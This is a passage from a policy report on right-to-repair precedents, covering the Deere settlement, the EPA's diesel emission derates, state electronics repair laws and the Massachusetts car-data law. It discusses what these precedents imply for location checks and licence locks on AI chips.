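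The order has no separate exception for safety or security, although Deere had relied on both arguments for years. Deere must let owners disable and reset electronic locks, immobilisers and security functions when a repair requires it. If a machine shuts itself down over emissions, the owner may restart it only in connection with a repair. Under a general clause, Deere need not do anything that conflicts with any law, regulation or official guidance, which leaves it some room to refuse. One engine supplier, unnamed in the public version, must also approve the release of functions for its control units.

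Deere admitted no wrongdoing. The order becomes legally binding only when Judge Johnston signs it, and the FTC's website still listed the case as pending in late July, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Deere will pay the five states $1 million for their costs and will pay farmers nothing.

Of the two settlements, only the class action would pay farmers, and the payments would be small. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* cites an estimate by Cade of about $395 each after legal fees. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, has objected that this is too little. The judge will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Deere and the farmers' lawyers have since agreed that the repair terms in both settlements mean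 the same thing.

### The farm coalition

Clipper's opponents had needed the computer industry's support, but the farmers had no large industry on their side, and the manufacturers and dealers were against them. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported that Clayton Haley, who runs a dealership in Carroll, Iowa, asked legislators to "get out of my balance sheet" and told them that farmers could already get what they needed.

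People outside farming could understand the farmers' complaint, because farmers can lose crops while waiting for a technician. In an earlier survey of 74 farmers by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2022) and the National Farmers Union, 77 per cent had bought older machines to avoid the newer software. That sample was also small and the survey had the same sponsors, but buying an older tractor is stronger evidence of annoyance than signing a petition.

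The other members wanted different things. Independent mechanics, many of them former dealer technicians, wanted the repair work. PIRG wanted lower costs for consumers and hoped for similar rules on other products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cared about the principle that owning the copyright in software should not give a company control over a physical machine, and its case was easier to explain with tractors than it had been with films. In a press release quoted by News From The States, the president of Montana's farmers' union said that farmers' unions had wanted access to the tools for over a decade.

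Republicans and Democrats could each describe the cause in their own terms. Derek Wulf, a Republican in the Iowa House, treated it as a matter of property, saying "if you bought it, you own it". J.D. Scholten, a Democrat, told the House that the bill was about competition, according to Vinton Today. Lina Khan, the FTC's Democratic chair, brought the suit. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, voted against it because it interrupted settlement talks, but after becoming chairman he kept the case going and settled it with the vote of another Republican, Mark Meador. The five state attorneys general were all Democrats.

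The members could work together because supplying the dealers' program satisfied most of them and nobody outside the industry stood to lose. The coalition had less success when it needed a legislature to act. Iowa Public Radio's *‘Right to repair’ farm equipment bill passes Iowa House* (2026) reported that the House passed Wulf's bill in April 2026. The bill would have required manufacturers to provide parts, software and tools, and given farmers ownership of their machines' data. But the session was nearly over, and in late August Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) still did not list Iowa among the eight states with repair laws.

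Legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 repair bills in 2026, for products ranging from wheelchairs to aircraft. Karl Bode of Techdirt had not seen any state enforce the repair laws already passed, many of which concern phones and computers. If states are not enforcing these laws, the federal order may help farmers more than another state law would, because Deere must report regularly to the FTC and a judge can hold it in contempt.

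### Repair without control of the firmware

Farmers won access to repair tools through an antitrust settlement, and in Colorado through a statute as well, but they did not win the right to replace the firmware. Under the order, repair means returning a machine to its factory specifications. Owners may install the software that Deere supplies, as dealers always could, but Deere keeps its intellectual property and need not release the source code. John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* says the company does not support customers modifying embedded software, citing safety, emissions, data security and resale value among its reasons.

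The copyright exemption allows lawful modification, so a farmer who rewrote a control unit's software might break no copyright law. Few farmers could do this without help, and neither Deere nor the order provides any. Wulf told the Iowa House that owners should be free to modify their equipment, but most of the coalition had asked for working tractors, and the coalition did not insist on more.

A location check on an AI chip would probably be compatible with a settlement of this kind, because the owner could repair the chip and reinstall its approved firmware without touching the check. Offline licensing would be harder to fit with such a settlement. A chip that slowed drastically when its licence expired would behave much like Anderson's tractor, and Deere must now give owners the means to restart a machine in that state. If a chip maker did the same, owners could undo the slowdown, which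 is the only means of enforcing the licence.

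## Diesel emission controls as a lock that protects third parties

Unlike most of Deere's locks, the software that stopped Kevin Anderson's tractor in Maryland was meant to protect third parties. It cut the engine's power because the tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid had run dry. The owner pays for this fluid and gets nothing back, while people nearby get cleaner air. An off-switch in an AI chip would similarly burden the owner to protect other people. Since August 2025 the US government has weakened the diesel lock several times, and in July 2026 it proposed removing it from new engines.

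### How the engine cuts its own power

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone and can trigger asthma attacks. Since 2010 manufacturers have fitted nearly all diesel trucks, and many tractors and construction machines, with a system called selective catalytic reduction. It sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a solution of urea in water, into the hot exhaust, where a catalyst turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), a joint filing by eight environmental groups, puts the price of the fluid at about $3.50 a gallon, which is enough to treat the exhaust from around 50 gallons of diesel.

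The engine runs without the fluid, although its NOx emissions can rise as much as a hundredfold. A driver could therefore save money by leaving the tank empty. To prevent this, manufacturers built in a penalty under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA):

1. Sensors check how much fluid is in the tank, whether it is the right fluid (water would fill the tank more cheaply), and whether the rest of the system is working.
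2. If a reading is wrong, a warning light comes on and a countdown starts.
3. If nobody fixes the fault in time, the software cuts the engine's power. EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* describes vehicles slowing to as little as five miles an hour.

When a diesel's emission controls detect a fault or tampering, the engine slows down, a penalty that EPA calls an inducement and truckers call a derate. Farm machines used to have only four hours before they went idle, according to a timeline from EPA (2026). The design is weak because a broken sensor can produce the same reading as a cheating driver, so the engine slows down in both cases.

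### The ban on defeat devices

The Clean Air Act bars anyone, including owners, from knowingly disabling a vehicle's emission controls, and from making, selling or installing parts whose main effect is to defeat them. Section 1201 of the copyright code similarly bans both circumventing a lock and supplying the tools to do it. EPA concentrates its enforcement on suppliers and commercial repair shops. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty for each act of tampering was $48,192 for a dealer and $4,819 for an individual.

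The most common defeat device is software. A "delete tune" reprograms the engine so that the owner can replace the exhaust treatment with a hollow pipe without triggering a warning light. Free-software campaigners want owners to be able to install this sort of modified firmware, but a delete tune harms people who had no part in the choice.

### How many trucks owners altered

In EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), enforcement staff estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from about 557,000 heavy pickups between 2009 and 2019. They worked from sales records that they had collected in investigations. They counted each delete tune as one altered truck, because the companies that sell tunes lock each copy to a single vehicle. (The sellers of defeat devices rely on a software lock of their own.)

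The staff knew of 57 product lines. They had the manufacturer's own sales figures for 18 and only some distributors' records for 27. For those 27, they judged whether the records covered 25, 50 or 75 per cent of sales and scaled the numbers up. They left out the other 12 for lack of data. Confirmed sales come to about 352,000 trucks, so more than a third of the headline figure depends on the scaling.

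They then estimated the extra pollution with a simple formula:

extra pollution = trucks altered × miles each truck had left to travel × (emissions per mile without controls − emissions per mile with them)

EPA staff took the mileage from the agency's standard schedules, which account for people driving old trucks less and eventually scrapping them. Where they had laboratory tests of altered trucks, they used those emission rates, which put NOx at 30 to 300 times the normal level. Elsewhere they used the certified emissions of older engines without the controls, which gave a smaller increase. They estimated that the altered trucks would emit about 570,000 tons of extra NOx and 5,000 tons of extra soot and other particles over their remaining lives. Adding nine million legal pickups to the roads would have produced about as much NOx.

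EPA warned that this was not a national estimate. The 557,000 trucks equal about 15 per cent of the pickups of that class registered in 2016 that were from model year 2003 or later. The true share could be higher, since the staff left out partial tampering and the 12 missing product lines. But tampering seems to be especially common among these pickups, so the 15 per cent can't be applied to freight trucks or tractors.

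About 353,000 of the altered trucks had older emission controls that used no exhaust fluid, so their owners could not have been trying to avoid a fluid-related shutdown. About half of the tampering happened by the time the truck was three years old. Some of the older controls may also have been unreliable, but many of these owners probably wanted more power or better mileage, which EPA lists among the usual motives.

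*Regarding House Bill HB0712* (Schaeffer, 2023), a diesel industry group's testimony on a Maryland right-to-repair bill, included a 10-page version of the study as an attachment.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Equipment breakdowns, the campaign for repair rights, and an administration that disliked the pollution rules all contributed to the changes. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, but the changes can be grouped by the pressure that best explains them.

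| Date | Change | Legal force | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Farm machines get up to 100 hours to deal with a fault, instead of 4 | Voluntary guidance to manufacturers | Unreliable equipment |
| January 2026 | Federal criminal cases over emissions software end | Prosecutors' discretion; civil penalties remain | Hostility to the rules |
| February and July 2026 | Manufacturers may not cite the Clean Air Act to withhold repair tools | Guidance on existing law | Repair politics |
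| March 2026 | Engines no longer need a fluid-quality sensor | Guidance without the force of law | Unreliable equipment |
| July 2026 | No power cuts in new engines | Proposed rule | Hostility to the rules, building on complaints about equipment |

Complaints about unreliable emission controls predate the Trump administration. In 2014 EPA let manufacturers of off-road engines give operators temporary relief from the controls in emergencies, and in 2022, under President Biden, it revised the engine power cuts for trucks from model year 2027 because users had complained. The guidance that EPA (2025) announced at the Iowa State Fair went further, but an industry representative told Transport Topics (*EPA to Curb DEF Shutdowns in New and Existing Trucks*) that the engine makers' trade association had led the effort. By July 2026 manufacturers had made the new software available for more than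 a million engines.

In February 2026 EPA demanded failure data from the 14 largest manufacturers, and it had data from 11 of them when it acted in March, according to Clean Trucking's *EPA strikes DEF sensor requirement, seeks to end derates over fluid quality* (2026). DieselNet (2026) reported that preliminary results suggested the sensors that test diesel exhaust fluid failed more often than other parts of the emission control system. The manufacturers had a financial interest in the results, since they pay for failed sensors under warranty. Still, the remedy was sensible, because EPA's *DEF Quality Monitoring Using Alternate Sensor Technologies* (2026) let them judge the fluid by measuring NOx in the exhaust, which is what the rules are meant to limit.

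The government's savings estimates are weaker evidence of how bad the breakdowns were. The Small Business Administration estimated the benefit of the March change at $13.79 billion a year, but its head had appeared with EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to promote the policy.

In June 2025, less than five months after the Federal Trade Commission sued it, Deere asked EPA to confirm that owners could temporarily override emission controls while making a repair. EPA (2026) confirmed this on 2 February 2026, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, accused manufacturers of having used the Clean Air Act to monopolise repairs. The agency added that the law had not changed. Equipment dealers agreed, saying in Farm Equipment's *Nothing's Changed with EPA Guidance on R2R Emissions Controls* that farmers could repair their machines but not modify them, as before. The practical gain was Deere's promise to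 add the override to its repair program, according to Western Ag Network's *EPA Guidance Allows Farmers, Independent Shops to Repair Equipment Emissions*.

On 1 July EPA (2026) applied the same reading to road vehicles. Manufacturers must supply repair information and tools on reasonable terms and may not insist on their own brand of parts, though they can keep their software code secret. None of this requires manufacturers to remove the power cuts, and an owner who restarts a truck to fix it still has to fix it. Repair campaigners had therefore won easier repairs with the lock still in place.

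In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop criminal cases over emissions software, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order affected more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. Blanche relied on an argument from a defendant's appeal that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so tampering with it is only a civil offence. EPA's career lawyers disagreed, but the agency's new enforcement chief ended its criminal investigations too.

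Unreliable sensors can't explain the Justice Department's decision to end these criminal prosecutions, because most of the people it helped were not stranded drivers. One earlier defendant, described in the department's *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and Its Owner Pay $10M*, had admitted tampering with the monitoring devices on about 300 trucks. The decision did not reflect a settled Republican position either. E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* notes that such cases were a major area of enforcement in Trump's first term as well as under Biden. The first Trump administration also published the 2020 study.

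Other decisions point the same way. In November 2025 Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the legal basis for the agency's climate rules on vehicles. That decision concerned a different pollutant, so it shows the administration's general attitude but is weak evidence of its position on exhaust fluid.

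### The proposal to end power cuts

EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), announced on 9 July, would replace the power cuts in new highway and off-road engines with visible or audible alerts. EPA also asked whether manufacturers should be able to do the same for engines already in use.

Faulty equipment explains only part of EPA's proposal. EPA could have removed the penalty only for sensor faults, but the proposal would also remove it for an empty tank, so a driver could ignore the alert and never buy fluid again. The proposal would also cancel longer emissions warranties due to start with model year 2027. Those warranties make the manufacturer pay for repairs, so an agency worried mainly about owners with broken parts would have had reason to keep them. EPA proposed cancelling them because it expected them to raise truck prices.

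EPA's proposal would keep the new NOx limit, which is more than 80 per cent stricter than the current one, according to CCJ's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*. EPA expects the proposal to preserve almost 90 per cent of the reductions it projected for the 2022 rule. Domonoske (2026), in *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules*, reports EPA's estimate that heavy trucks would emit 4.2 per cent more NOx in 2030 than under the existing rules and 11.6 per cent more by 2055. EPA did not model the effect on health.

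Environmental groups argue that the cut in engine power is the main reason drivers comply, and that EPA made no attempt to measure the pollution that removing it would cause. They calculate that if 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without diesel exhaust fluid, the extra NOx would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths by 2055. At 20 per cent, the range is 156,000 to 347,000.

The groups chose these percentages as scenarios, not forecasts. The pickup study suggests that the higher one is not absurd, but freight companies have more to lose from civil penalties than a pickup's owner, and many would keep buying a cheap fluid. Leaving a tank empty is also much easier than installing a delete tune, though, which could push the number up. The groups are probably right that EPA should have estimated how many drivers would leave it empty, since the case for the proposal depends on that number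 being small.

The rule was not final in mid-November (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*). The Diesel Liberation Act, a bill introduced in March, would write much the same sensor policy into statute, according to Overdrive's *Trump, EPA, Congress hope to save truckers billions with Diesel Liberation Act*.

### A public purpose was not enough

The public benefit of cleaner air did not protect the engine power cut once it had stranded enough people who were obeying the law. Those people also had a political advantage, because a farmer knows exactly which machine stopped and when, while somebody with asthma can't trace an attack to a particular truck. Most people protected by an AI safety lock would be like the person with asthma, because they would never learn of the accident it had prevented.

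The precedent has limits. The engine power cut lasted about 15 years and grew milder before anyone proposed ending it, and it might have survived in that form under a different administration. The ban on defeat devices is still law. AI accelerators also have far fewer owners than diesel engines, although a cloud company whose chips stopped by mistake could lose much more in a day than a trucker could.

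EPA's proposal would keep the alert and remove the penalty. A location check that only reports to a regulator resembles the alert, so it could withstand similar complaints more easily than an offline licence, which needs the penalty to work. Petrie suggested chip licences that last for days, which is close to the 100 hours that EPA now recommends for farm machines and far longer than the original four. Licences that long would give an honest operator time to replace a faulty meter, but they would also let a dishonest one run unlicensed computing for several days.

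## Phone and computer repair laws and what they exempt

Apple says it checks the parts in an iPhone, a practice called parts pairing, to protect the phone's owner, whereas emission controls slow a diesel engine to protect people near the road. Oregon legislators rejected Apple's reason and in 2024 banned most parts pairing in household electronics. Colorado and Washington followed. Most state repair laws, though, exempt the kind of equipment that data centres buy.

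### A replacement iPhone screen

A screen repair on an iPhone of the early 2020s went like this:

1. Apple had given the original screen an identification number and recorded it against the phone's serial number.
2. A repair shop took an undamaged screen from another iPhone of the same model and fitted it. The picture appeared and the phone responded to touch.
3. The phone read the new screen's number, found that it did not match the record, and warned the owner that the part might not be genuine. It also turned off True Tone, which adjusts the screen's colours to the light in the room.
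4. The shop could restore the feature only through Apple's own software, which updated the record if Apple approved the part.

A replacement battery powered the phone normally, but the phone no longer showed the battery's condition. Apple had made both parts, and both worked. The check mainly stopped shops from salvaging parts from broken phones, which was often the cheapest way to repair a phone.

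### The bans in Oregon and Colorado

According to the Oregon Capital Chronicle's *‘Right to repair’ bill passes Legislature, heads to Gov. Kotek*, Apple's witness in Oregon, John Perry, insisted that parts pairing protects private data and the customer's security. Representative Neron responded with a letter from the Federal Trade Commission, which argued that pairing makes repairs more expensive and leads people to replace devices too soon. Apple's argument is reasonable for a fingerprint reader, since a tampered one might let a thief into the phone, but it is much weaker for a battery.

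The Oregon House passed the bill on 4 March 2024, and Engadget's *Oregon’s new Right to Repair bill targets anti-repair practices* described its ban on parts pairing as the first. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024), a manufacturer may not use pairing to do any of the following:

- stop or hinder an owner or independent shop from installing a working part, even one the manufacturer has not approved
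- reduce the device's functionality or performance
- show misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner can't dismiss at once

The ban on pairing covers devices that first went on sale after 1 January 2025. Manufacturers may still use pairing to limit a battery that has overheated.

Colorado adopted almost the same three prohibitions in May 2024, for equipment new to the market after 1 January 2026. TSS Colorado's *Legislature gives final approval to digital electronics right-to-repair bill* reported that the state Senate had made several changes to the bill, mostly because manufacturers wanted more assurance about security. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) therefore allows pairing for standalone biometric parts such as fingerprint readers, and for keeping a record of repairs.

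In April 2024, weeks after Oregon acted, Apple announced that shops and owners would be able to fit used Apple parts in recent iPhones with full function. The phone would still check each part's identity, but many more genuine parts could pass, and the phone would calibrate them itself. Apple would also extend its anti-theft lock to parts so that thieves could not profit from breaking up stolen phones. Apple did not credit Oregon, though the timing suggests that the law contributed to the change.

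### How many laws, and who enforces them

Published counts of state repair laws disagree because they count different things. *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a page by the law firm Faegre Drinker, listed 13 states in July 2026, but some of their laws cover only cars or wheelchairs. Nine states had laws on electronics. Techdirt's list of eight states includes Massachusetts, whose law covers only vehicles, and omits Connecticut and Kansas. The Kansas law starts in July 2027, so eight electronics laws were in force by late 2026, in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas and Washington.

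Newer laws are not always stricter. Texas's law, which took effect on 1 September 2026, lets manufacturers require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part or tool works, according to the Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). Oregon forbids something close to this. The Repair Association's 2026 model bill, described in its *Right to Repair Legislation*, would instead require manufacturers to supply repair tools that work offline.

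In most of these states only the attorney general can sue, and Techdirt knew of none that had sued by late August 2026. Oregon's penalties of up to $1,000 a day do not begin until July 2027, and the Texas attorney general must first give a manufacturer 30 days to fix a violation.

Colorado allows private suits, and the first ones came in August 2026. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reports that Acme Revival, a company that connects customers with repair technicians, sued Toast, Owl Labs and Blackmagic Design for withholding parts, manuals or software. Toast makes restaurant payment terminals, Owl Labs makes meeting-room cameras, and Blackmagic Design makes digital camera equipment. Acme says it has had hundreds of requests to repair Toast devices and could not complete some of them. Because Toast's customers are restaurants rather than households,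 the laws in several other states might not cover its terminals.

EU countries also had to apply Europe's main repair law, the Right to Repair Directive of 2024, by July 2026, as Briefly's *Find Your Fix* notes. Manufacturers of listed products must offer repairs at a reasonable price after the legal guarantee ends. They may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, such as protecting intellectual property. The list includes phones, washing machines and servers, but the directive applies only to goods that consumers buy, so it would not cover a server in a company's data centre.

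### The exemptions

An AI accelerator is digital, expensive and contains a lot of firmware, so it would fit the broad definitions at the start of several of these laws. Whether those laws would apply to it therefore depends on their exemptions. The New York exemptions described here come from a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *New York Law Will Regulate Consumer Device Repair Options*, and the others come from the statutes.

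| State | Business and data-centre equipment | Security functions |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Exempt if sold under business or government contracts and not offered at retail | Manufacturers need not provide passwords or security codes |
| Minnesota | Exempt if "intended for use in critical infrastructure" | Exempt if a tool "could reasonably be used to compromise cybersecurity" |
| California | Includes products "sold to schools, businesses, local governments", but only certain types | Protects antitheft measures "set by the owner" |
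| Oregon | Covers only goods "generally used for personal, family or household purposes" | Protects antitheft and privacy measures that the owner sets |
| Colorado | No exemption for business sales, data centres or critical infrastructure | As in Oregon; no duty to help reset electronic security locks |

The California Legislature's *Right to Repair Act* (2023) protects a school that buys laptops, but it takes its list of covered products from an older part of the state's business code. The California Bureau of Household Goods and Services' *The Right to Repair Act* (2024), an advisory to manufacturers, confirms that the product must be an "electronic set", an appliance, an antenna or a rotator. The code's definition of an electronic set covers equipment normally used in homes and home offices, which leaves out a rack of AI accelerators.

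Oregon's definition nearly matches the wording that the Free Software Foundation took from consumer-warranty law for its own licence. Oregon also excludes any product that "has never been available for retail sale to a consumer". Its law would cover a gaming graphics card that can run AI models but not a data-centre GPU.

Minnesota's law is harder to apply. The Minnesota Legislature's *Digital Fair Repair* protects businesses as well as individuals, so it might cover a university's AI server. But its critical infrastructure exemption uses a federal definition that includes systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. A manufacturer could argue that its accelerators are intended for such systems, and could also invoke the cybersecurity exemption.

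The security clauses in California, Oregon and Colorado would help a chipmaker less. They protect settings the owner has chosen, such as a lock that makes a stolen laptop useless. A manufacturer or a government would choose to add a location check or a licence meter, so these clauses would not excuse a chipmaker from sharing tools that affect such features.

That leaves Colorado as the clearest case. TechFinitive's *Colorado’s Right To Repair law is first to include business-to-business repairs* noted that the law's coverage of businesses got more attention in 2024 than the state's ban on parts pairing. A chipmaker might claim that servers fall under Colorado's exemption for "industrial" equipment, but the law lists that word alongside construction, mining and forestry machinery. Manufacturers evidently doubted this argument, because they asked for an explicit exemption in 2026.

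### Colorado's critical-infrastructure bill

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026) proposed exempting "information technology equipment that is intended for use in critical infrastructure" from the state's repair law. Minnesota uses the same words. Techdirt's *Tech Companies Fail To Kill Colorado’s ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported that Cisco, which makes network equipment, and IBM backed the exemption.

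The Consumer Technology Association, a manufacturers' trade group, told legislators that repair tools for critical infrastructure, such as data centres, could help attackers. It also said that Colorado was the only one of nine states to include critical infrastructure in its repair law, and that the other eight had all recognised the security risk. The claim about the other eight is overstated, because California and Oregon have no exemption for critical infrastructure. Their laws leave out most data-centre equipment because legislators wrote them for household goods.

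Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the federal definition was too broad, and iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation’s Strongest* pointed out that the bill named no particular products. Chad MacDonald, who runs a one-person IT company and looks after systems in several county jails, explained that a network switch in an emergency call centre is often the same model as one in a law firm, so a technician could not tell from the equipment whether the law applied.

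Todd Bone, who had repaired equipment in government data centres for more than 35 years, described military systems that stayed in use long after their manufacturers had stopped supporting them. Erin Rosa, a security consultant, argued that restricting repair to a few companies makes weaknesses harder to find. (One resident who registered against the bill attacked the right to repair itself, and had probably misread it.)

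The Senate tried to address the complaint about breadth by letting the attorney general review whether a product qualified for the exemption. The attorney general would have considered whether manufacturers sold it through business or government contracts rather than in shops. The amended bill passed the Senate 22–13 on 16 April. Eleven days later, a House committee killed it by voting 7–4 to postpone it indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026).

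Techdirt partly credits articles in *Wired* and *Ars Technica*. Legislators also could not dismiss the people who submitted written testimony as hobbyists, since they maintained jails, hospitals and military computers. Repair firms like Bone's have had less reason to work on AI accelerators, because most are new enough that their makers still support them. They will have more reason when the first large fleets age.

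### The copyright round

A state repair law does not suspend Section 1201, the federal ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office is now considering exemptions to the ban in a round that ends in 2027. According to the Tech Care Association, the office plans to recommend renewing the exemption for repairing consumer devices. Comments on proposals for new exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

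The last round is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants an exemption for servers. Public Knowledge and iFixit asked the Librarian of Congress to let owners break locks to repair commercial and industrial equipment, including business IT systems. The Librarian agreed only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines. Unless the current round produces a repair exemption that covers AI accelerators, a data-centre operator who broke a lock on one to repair it would have none.

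### What a chipmaker would have to do

If a company in Colorado buys a server full of AI accelerators, the manufacturer must offer the company the manuals, parts, firmware and tools that it provides for repairs. The manufacturer does not have to publish source code. It also does not have to create a tool for removing a location check or a licence meter, because it only has to share what already exists for repair. Deere's settlement is similar in that farmers receive what dealers have.

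The ban on parts pairing might reach further. Colorado defines pairing as using software "to identify component parts through a unique identifier", and forbids manufacturers from using it to reduce a device's performance. An offline licence would name one chip by its identity number, and the chip would slow down when the licence expired. If the chip counts as a component of the server, this could be illegal pairing on a literal reading. A court might well disagree, because the legislature was thinking of replacement parts and the slowdown would result from an expired licence, regardless of who installed the chip. No court has considered the question. A location check that only reports would not violate the ban on either reading, because it doesn't reduce performance.

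Even read literally, Colorado's act would restrict only licensing that a chipmaker adopted by choice. Congress could still require a lock that the act would otherwise forbid, because a federal requirement would override a conflicting state ban. The act also does not authorise owners to alter equipment so that it breaks federal law.

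## Cars: open repair data and the impaired-driving mandate

Carmakers have argued since 2020 that federal law overrides a Massachusetts law on access to vehicle data. They say the state law would let hackers into cars. A separate dispute in Congress concerns a 2021 mandate for technology that detects a drunk driver and stops the car from moving. In both disputes the argument for control was safety, made by manufacturers in Massachusetts and by campaigners against drunk driving in Congress.

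### The Massachusetts vehicle data law

Massachusetts voters approved their first repair measure for cars in 2012, by a large majority. Two years later the carmakers signed a memorandum of understanding with the independent repair industry, promising garages the diagnostic information and tools that dealers had. Deere signed its memorandum with the Farm Bureau nine years after that.

Newer cars also have telematics, a built-in mobile connection that sends data about the car to its manufacturer. A manufacturer that learns of a fault before the owner does can direct the owner to a dealer, while an independent garage doesn't learn of the fault until the car arrives. In November 2020 nearly three-quarters of the state's voters approved a second measure to open this connection. Manufacturers spent $25 million opposing it, according to Senator Warren's office (2023).

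The lawyer Bigelow (2026), in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*, describes two requirements:

- Access to a car's diagnostic system must be standardised and must not need the manufacturer's authorisation.
- A car with telematics must have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform", common to all models, which gives owners and independent garages direct access for repairs.

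The platform rule began with model year 2022 and covers "mechanical data", according to the law firm Seyfarth. Manufacturers could still check who was connecting, but only through the common platform, so they could no longer decide alone whom to let in. The platform did not yet exist when voters approved the rule.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, sued within weeks. It argued that manufacturers could not obey both the state law and the federal vehicle-safety act because the necessary technology did not exist, and that the state law would obstruct Congress's goals for vehicle safety.

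### The regulator's warning and the Bluetooth compromise

The case was still undecided when the state attorney general, Andrea Campbell, began enforcing the law on 1 June 2023. On 13 June the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told 22 manufacturers that federal law overrode the state law. Bloomberg Law's *New US Agency Joins Fray Over Massachusetts Repair Law, Car Data* (2023) reported the agency's warning that hackers could take control of cars remotely. Manufacturers could have complied by switching telematics off, but Mondaq's *NHTSA Sides With Automakers* (2023) notes that NHTSA objected to that too, because drivers would lose its safety benefits.

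The Auto Care Association, which represents the independent repair industry, replied that NHTSA had misread the law as requiring unencrypted data and allowing anyone to send commands to a car. The reply is mostly persuasive, since a standard platform can use encryption and check credentials. But a platform open to every garage in the state would need many credentials, and someone who stole one might be able to reach many cars.

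Ten weeks after its warning, NHTSA accepted a compromise. In a letter of 22 August, NHTSA (2023) said it was concerned about the ability to send commands to safety systems remotely and "at scale". With a short-range link such as Bluetooth, both a garage and an attacker would have to be near the car, so an attacker could reach only a few cars at a time. The agency agreed that federal law would not override the state law if manufacturers complied in this way. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) confirmed that a short-range platform was one way to comply but did not rule out others. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes the office's lawyer listing cellular and Wi-Fi connections as well.

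The Auto Care Association (2023) rejected the Bluetooth option because it did not create the "level playing field" that voters expected. Garages could read a car's data in their own workshops, but only the manufacturer could read it remotely. In a December letter, Representative Auchincloss's office (2023) pointed out that NHTSA let manufacturers keep the remote access it considered dangerous for garages to have, even though it had said that people seeking to repair a car did not necessarily pose a greater security risk than anyone else.

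That criticism is fair, because a thief could steal a manufacturer's credentials too. NHTSA's position still makes some engineering sense, since each extra party with remote access gives an attacker another target. That is a reason to have few remote links, but it does not explain why the manufacturer should hold the only one.

### The 2025 ruling and the appeal

On 11 February 2025 Judge Denise Casper dismissed the carmakers' suit. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) reports that the Alliance lacked standing and had not proved that the state law obstructed Congress's purposes. A summary in Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* adds that the decision centred on a narrow reading of the law's scope. The state therefore kept its law partly because the judge took it to require less than the carmakers had feared.

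The judge also heard evidence that the security problem could be solved. Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* reports that Craig Smith, a security expert who donated his time to the state's side, testified that carmakers were fully capable of building a secure open system. Secure Repairs, which campaigns for repair rights, gives this testimony much of the credit for the ruling.

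The Alliance appealed, and the federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 3 February 2026. The carmakers argued that the law in effect stopped them from controlling access at all, because the common platform still did not exist. The state answered that they could disable telematics in cars sold in Massachusetts, as two manufacturers had done. One judge was "troubled" by that answer, and others observed that NHTSA considered telematics important for safety. The judges urged both sides to try mediation, but the state refused, calling it "unproductive and dilatory".

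The court had not ruled by 24 August, as Bigelow and Wilson (2026) reported in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*. Nearly six years after Massachusetts voted for open access to cars' telematics, the most visible effect of the law was that some new cars in the state had no working telematics.

Maine's voters approved a similar law in 2023. Governor Janet Mills signed amendments in April 2026 that left most of the law intact, created a commission to oversee it, and postponed the deadline for the common platform to 1 September 2027. The Alliance is also suing in Maine.

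### The REPAIR Act

A federal law could set one rule on access to repair data for every state. Representatives Neal Dunn, a Republican, and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the REPAIR Act. The version introduced in February 2025 would have given owners and the garages they chose the same data as dealers, at the same cost and by the same method, including over telematics.

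On 21 May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee removed the wireless provisions. CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs* (2026) reports that the replacement text would write into law the 2014 memorandum and a similar 2015 one for commercial vehicles, and let the FTC enforce them. The FTC would also study privacy, cybersecurity and safety, and report by 2030. The committee put this text into a broader vehicle bill and approved it 48–1, according to its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

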